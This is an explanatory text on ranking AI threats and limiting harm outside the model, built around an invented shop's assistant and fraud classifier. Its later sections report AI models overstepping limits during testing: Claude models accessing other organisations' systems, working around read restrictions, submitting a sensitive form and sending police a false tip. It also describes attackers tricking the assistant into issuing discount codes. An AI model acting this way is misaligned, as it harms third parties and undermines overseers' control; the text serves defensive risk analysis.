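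The shop can't get its probabilities from this collection either. News outlets report a deleted database but not a fraudulent coat order. Nobody knows how many agents worked without trouble over the same period, and the collection doesn't cover fraud classifiers or recommendation engines.

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents as tests, each with a second version that lacked only the suspected cause. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent when the cause was missing. The shop could test its own assistant the same way. If a hazard came up twice a month and the assistant failed a quarter of the time, the shop could expect one accident every two months.

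### When the order depends on a guess

At a monthly probability of 5 per cent, evasion ranks above discount abuse because its expected loss is €1,000 higher. At 4 per cent, its expected loss falls to €10,400 and discount abuse comes first. The order changes at about 4.6 per cent. Nobody at the shop can tell 4 per cent from 5, which is the difference between one attack every 25 months and one every 20. The loss from an attack is uncertain too. If a missed fraud cost €90 instead of €100, evasion's expected loss would be €11,700 even at 5 per cent, and discount abuse would again come first.

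The shop's own history is of limited help in estimating the probability of an attack. If that probability were 12 per cent a month, the shop would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attack in two years. Two quiet years are therefore weak evidence against any monthly probability below 12 per cent.

The shop can replace each guessed probability with a range, such as 1 to 10 per cent for evasion, 15 to 45 per cent for discount abuse, and 10 to 30 per cent for the data-feed fault.

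| Threat | Lowest expected loss | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | €2,600 | €26,000 |
| Discount abuse | €6,000 | €18,000 |
| Data-feed fault | €1,320 | €3,960 |

Discount abuse costs the shop more than the data-feed fault at any values in these ranges. Evasion could rank first or last, so the shop should focus its research on it, for instance by asking its payment company how often similar shops face such attacks.

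The shop should also check whether the order of the threats affects what it will do. Suppose one measure halves the loss from evasion for €2,000 a month, and another halves the loss from discount abuse for €1,000. After its cost, the measure against evasion saves €4,500 a month at 5 per cent and €3,200 at 4 per cent. The measure against discount abuse saves €5,000 in both cases. Both measures are worth buying, but if the shop can afford only one, it should choose the one against discount abuse. The choice depends on how much each measure costs and how well it works, as well as on the size of the threat, so the biggest threat is not always the best place to spend money.

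### Numbers or plain categories

Categories such as low, medium and high are about as precise as most teams' knowledge of their threats. A group can sort 30 threats this way in an afternoon, and nobody will mistake "medium" for a measurement. FRAME's scores of 5.984 and 5.593 depend partly on somebody's impression of how easily a customer could alter an input, so the difference between them is a weak basis for ranking one attack above another. Teams that use numbers can also neglect harms that have no price.

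But a category also contains a guess. When the shop labels evasion "low", it has estimated a probability below 10 per cent, and nobody can correct that estimate later if it isn't written down. Two colleagues who disagree over "medium" and "high" may only be using the words differently. If one says 3 per cent and the other 30, they can ask each other for evidence. The shop also needs numbers to calculate the point at which the order of the threats changes, or to compare a threat with the price of a countermeasure.

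The shop can use categories with stated limits to set aside the threats that are clearly minor, then estimate ranges for the few that remain, where a wrong choice would be expensive. Calculating a number and then replacing it with a category, as DREAD does, has little benefit because the label "medium risk" hides any meaningful differences between scores of 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2. If those differences aren't meaningful, the team can assign the category without calculating the scores.

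### Rare but very large harms

Expected loss is least useful when attacks could bankrupt the organisation. Suppose the shop has €500,000 in reserve. Two months of evasion in one year would cost €520,000 and bankrupt it, and at 5 per cent a month there is about a 12 per cent chance of at least two. Discount abuse could not bankrupt the shop by itself, because even an attack every month would cost only €480,000. The risk of bankruptcy is a better reason to take evasion seriously than its €1,000 lead in the table. The 12 per cent figure holds only if one attack does not affect the chance of another. In practice, thieves who succeeded once would probably come back, although the shop would also be more alert.

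Multiplying probability by loss does not work for rarer events, because the shop cannot estimate their probability accurately enough. A loss of €130 million with a probability of one in 10,000 each month also has an expected value of €13,000. If the true probability were one in 1,000, the expected value would be €130,000, and the shop would need centuries of records to tell which probability was right. Microsoft accepts that teams cannot anticipate every misuse, and advises them to assess how bad a failure could be and to reduce its likelihood or its impact. For the largest harms, the shop can set a limit that no single failure may exceed, whatever its probability. It can apply the same rule to harms on which it refuses to put a monetary value, such as a patient being hospitalised because the classifier blocked an order for medicine.

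With such a rule, the shop can also require somebody to name each step from the failure to the harm, as in the routes of Bitton and colleagues. Otherwise, the team could keep giving priority to the worst disaster anyone can imagine and never deal with ordinary fraud. The patient's case meets this requirement because the classifier blocks the order, no nearby pharmacy has the medicine, and the patient misses several doses. If nobody can describe the steps, the team can record the worry and return to it when the system changes.

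## Limiting the harm outside the model

A model does not have to resist every attack if the surrounding system limits what a wrong output can do. The invented shop, for example, can decide that no single failure of its customer-service assistant may cost more than €5. It cannot train a language model to respect that limit every time, but it can program its checkout to reject any discount code worth more. Shoppers may then fool the assistant as often as before, but each success costs the shop at most €5.

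### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues argue on these grounds that most companies can manage attacks without a robust model. They compare the average cost per prediction of a normal model and a robust one:

normal model = c(1 − p)(1 − A) + ap

robust model = c(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + ap(1 − A + z)

A is the normal model's accuracy, z is the accuracy a company gives up by choosing the robust model, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c, and an error that an attacker causes costs a. Every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. Setting the two costs equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

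z = apA ÷ (c(1 − p) + ap)

The paper's own simplification is missing a z, but its example, with 95 per cent accuracy and 1 per cent attacks, is correct.

A control outside the model changes the inputs to this equation. Suppose, in the same example, a cap reduces the cost of a successful attack from ten times the cost of an ordinary error to half the cost of one. The most accuracy the company should give up then falls from 8.7 points to about 0.5, so a robust model would have to be nearly as accurate as the normal one to be worth using. Measures that discourage attackers lower p, which has a similar effect.

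The savings from the robust model also have to cover the cost of training it. With invented figures of €10 per error and a loss of half a percentage point of accuracy, the robust model saves €4,500 over 100,000 predictions, which would not cover much extra computation.

Raff and colleagues then discuss three types of attack. They consider evasion realistic, because an attacker only needs to be able to submit inputs. They call theft of a model or its data "solvable". A company can use differential privacy, which adds random noise to a model's answers so that they reveal little about any one person. Copying a model may also take more work than it is worth. Researchers copied a translation service for one pair of languages, but copying the whole service would require repeating the attack over 5,000 times.

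They rate poisoning "unrealistic" for the average company. A company that digitally signs each training example and its label can detect any later change and restore an earlier copy. They also set aside attackers who know everything about a model, since people with that much access usually have easier options. For example, someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record instead of the scan.

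Raff and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement rather than measured frequencies. Their rating for poisoning does not suit the shop's recommendation engine, because anyone who opens an account can add to the engine's training data. A signature would not help against a seller's false rating, since it would show only that nobody had altered the rating after it arrived. None of their eight cases involves an assistant that people can argue with.

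Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and banks because of who attacks them. Governments face hostile states with the resources to try many attacks at once, and banks offer a reward large enough to attract attackers continually. Cylance's problem was instead that its antivirus program ran on customers' own computers, where anyone could take it apart. Raff and colleagues think robust methods were among the few defences available. They also expect that as companies fix their ordinary security weaknesses, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in, so they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

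### A €5 cap on discounts

Without a cap, an attacker who sought the shop's €40 codes gained €0.70 per attempt. With the cap, and the same invented success rate and cost, the calculation becomes:

2% × €5 − €0.10 = €0

An attacker who makes 50,000 attempts still obtains about 1,000 codes, but the codes are now worth €5,000 in total, the same as the cost of the attempts. The shop's loss falls from €40,000 to €5,000, although the assistant is no harder to fool.

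The cap leaves no margin for error. If attempts cost half as much, or succeed 3 per cent of the time, the attacker gains €0.05 from each. At the 95 per cent success rate that optimised messages reached in one test, the gain would be €4.65. The shop therefore also needs to limit its total loss. If the assistant may issue at most 200 codes a month and each code works only once, the shop can lose no more than €1,000 a month at any success rate.

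Both limits can hurt honest customers. An attacker might use up all 200 codes on the first day, leaving shoppers with real complaints to wait for an employee. A customer whose parcel was late would also receive €5 instead of the €40 the shop used to give. The shop could keep the larger code for these customers by having the checkout issue it only when the carrier's records show a late delivery, regardless of what the customer says.

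### What each control limits

A value cap limits the size of one loss. Other controls limit how many losses occur, or how long each one lasts.

| Control | What it limits | Example at the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value cap | Size of each loss | No code above €5 | Many small losses |
| Fixed rule | Which outputs take effect | No €40 code unless the carrier recorded a late delivery | The carrier's record is wrong |
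| Human approval | How many wrong outputs take effect | An employee approves large refunds | The employee misses the mistake |
| Delay | Harm from mistakes that someone notices in time | Codes start working the next morning | The evidence arrives too late |
| Rate limit | Losses per day or month | 200 codes a month | Honest customers have to wait |
| Reversal | How long the harm lasts | An employee cancels unused codes | People have already acted on the output |

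The cap and the delivery rule work for attacker-desired outputs, but they don't help an honest shopper whose order the fraud classifier blocks. A rate limit on the classifier's decisions would. The classifier blocks about 96 orders on an ordinary day and 228 when the data feed breaks. If the payment system let it block only 150 a day automatically and sent the rest to an employee, the broken feed would produce 78 checks, or six and a half hours of work at five minutes each. The employee could release most of those orders, and the number of checks would alert staff to the fault.

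A delay is useful only if evidence of abuse arrives before it ends. An attacker with 100 accounts needs just over eight hours for 50,000 attempts, so an overnight delay would let the shop see a thousand new codes before anyone used them. Holding every parcel for a day would do little against card fraud, because cardholders take weeks to complain.

OWASP says such limits must sit outside the model. Telling the assistant in its instructions not to issue codes above €5 doesn't enforce a cap, because the model might misread the instruction or an attacker might get the model to ignore it. OWASP's example of a proper rule is that a moving car keeps its boot shut, even if the driver seems to ask for it to be opened.

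The right control depends partly on how often a failure happens. Microsoft suggests that people can handle rare, severe failures, while frequent ones need automatic controls that work at scale. The shop could ask an employee to review every blocked order for medicine, but not every €5 code.

### Evaded rules and permanent harm

One objection is that attackers can evade both rules and models. Raff and colleagues reply that people who write a rule by hand can work out how someone might evade it, and should discard it if that looks easy. This is true of short rules, but it is demanding for the person writing them.

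A rule that limits the damage still works after an attacker adapts to it, whereas a rule for recognising thieves, such as one that holds large orders to new addresses, fails once thieves learn the criteria. A thief who keeps every order below a €300 limit can't steal more than €300 at a time, but can still place many orders. In the Vietnamese money-laundering case, banks required a face check only for larger transfers, and the ring had hundreds of accounts. OWASP recommends limiting the running total as well as each action, but a limit on each account's total does little if the attacker can open more accounts.

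The objection about permanent harm is harder to answer. The shop can cancel a code or reopen an account, but nobody can give a patient back the doses they missed. For harms like this, the control has to act before the output takes effect. A request for approval has to come before the action for the same reason. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks after doing something irreversible, the person is only being notified and has no control.

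Controls also shift some of the harm onto other people. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can inconvenience users. One measure they suggest, requiring a credit card at sign-up, would deter some attackers but also exclude people without one. The classifier's error rate would not include these people, because their orders would never reach it. The shop should therefore ask who a control harms, as it does for the model.

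### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Human approval is the most common safeguard against irreversible harm, but recent experiments suggest it is weaker than it sounds. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an AI agent's proposed actions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposals broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file, and nothing in the request shows that it contains the full invoices.

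| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

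Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain, because the estimated range includes zero and the experiment had only 20 people per version. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They probably had more reason to be alert than most employees do, since every second request was unsafe.

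The shop can put these rates into its own formula. Suppose it goes back to €40 codes but requires an employee's approval for each one. If employees approved 55 per cent of the undeserved codes, the attacker would still gain 2% × 55% × €40 − €0.10, or €0.34 per attempt. At 24.2 per cent, the gain would be about €0.09. Employees would have to reject seven out of eight undeserved codes to remove the profit. The €5 cap also removes it, without employee review.

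Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks where each file came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. With this software, one agent's rate of unsafe actions taking effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. The figures come from a separate test and are not directly comparable with the volunteers', but they support enforcing a rule automatically wherever someone can state it precisely.

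People can also miss mistakes without realising it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants caught and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily found the fault when the checks failed visibly.

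Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of the hidden mistakes and beginners 17 per cent, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. An employee who has a few seconds for each refund is therefore unlikely to find a subtle error, and the shop can't treat that employee's confidence as evidence that the refund was correct.

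The number of approval requests matters too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity see approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who get used to confirmation prompts start to approve without looking. OWASP suggests sorting actions by risk so that people see only the important ones. It also recommends letting the agent prepare an action, such as a batch of refunds, for an employee to release in the payment system. The employee then sees the actual refunds instead of the agent's summary.

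Approval can be useless as a control unless the approver has a reason to refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how developers design agents to ask their users for approval. This can protect a user from an agent's mistakes, but the user of the shop's assistant is the shopper, who wants the €40 code and will approve it.

### Permissions set the upper limit

An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as a function that issues refunds or a browser that opens web pages. Its permissions for those tools set the upper limit of the impact. If the shop's assistant has no access to the product catalogue, no message can make it delete the catalogue.

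In its 2026 guidance, Microsoft assumes that a model may misunderstand what people want. It aims to limit the "blast radius", how far the damage from one failure can spread, instead of trying to enforce perfect behaviour. It says teams should give an agent only the access it needs, list the outside services it may contact, and require human approval for irreversible actions. Microsoft regards some remaining risk as normal, but tells teams to rethink any feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm to people.

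OWASP adds that an agent should act with the rights of the person it serves. The shop's assistant could then refund only the orders of the shopper it is talking to, so tricking it would not give anyone access to another customer's money. OWASP also recommends that an unsupervised agent do no more than two of three things in a session: read untrusted text, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside world. The shop's assistant does all three, because it reads shoppers' messages, looks up their orders and issues codes. By this standard, the shop should either have an employee release the codes or take away one of the other abilities.

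Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take. The assistant can still give a €5 code to the wrong customer, and a support agent that is allowed to email customers can send them false information.

The limit also depends on the agent's actual permissions, which may differ from those in the design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. An analyst working only from the design would have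 concluded that no outsider could be harmed. The shop should therefore test its limits directly, such as by trying to create a €6 code with the assistant's own credentials.

### Actions that nobody asked for

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes further cases in which Anthropic's models took unintended actions on real websites. Models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on what they could read. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the incidents in the security tests.

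Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* that, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that nobody noticed for two months. A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and withdrawing it two months later would not undo either harm.

The three impact questions do not cover this case well. The model did not misclassify an input in the usual sense, and no attacker wanted the tip. Nor was there a loss of reliability, which would mean a fall in quality across many cases rather than a single false tip. A team that asked only those three questions could have examined the test carefully without considering the police.

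The chain of questions behind them still works once someone has thought of the form. Police officers act on the tip, they and the people it concerns may be harmed, and the sender may hear nothing for weeks. But the chain lacks a question that leads the team to the form. For each tool, the team can ask, "What is the worst thing the agent could do with this, whether because of an attacker, a mistake or no obvious reason?" This question also covers the polite customer who receives an improper discount, and most of the harmful accidents that Wang and colleagues collected.

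A tool can allow more harm than its name suggests. For example, many web pages contain forms, and a web-browsing agent that can fill them in can contact a police force, place an order or make a complaint in somebody's name. The upper limit on the harm is then very hard to state.

Rijo (2026) writes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic says the software blocked every case in the report, but this is a modest test because the company already knew about those cases. Rijo also notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs with one, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often an agent with a browser does something similar.

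The shop can apply the same remedy while giving up much less. If its assistant needs the web only to track parcels, the shop can limit it to the carrier's tracking pages. The assistant may still misread a delivery date, but it won't be able to reach a police form.
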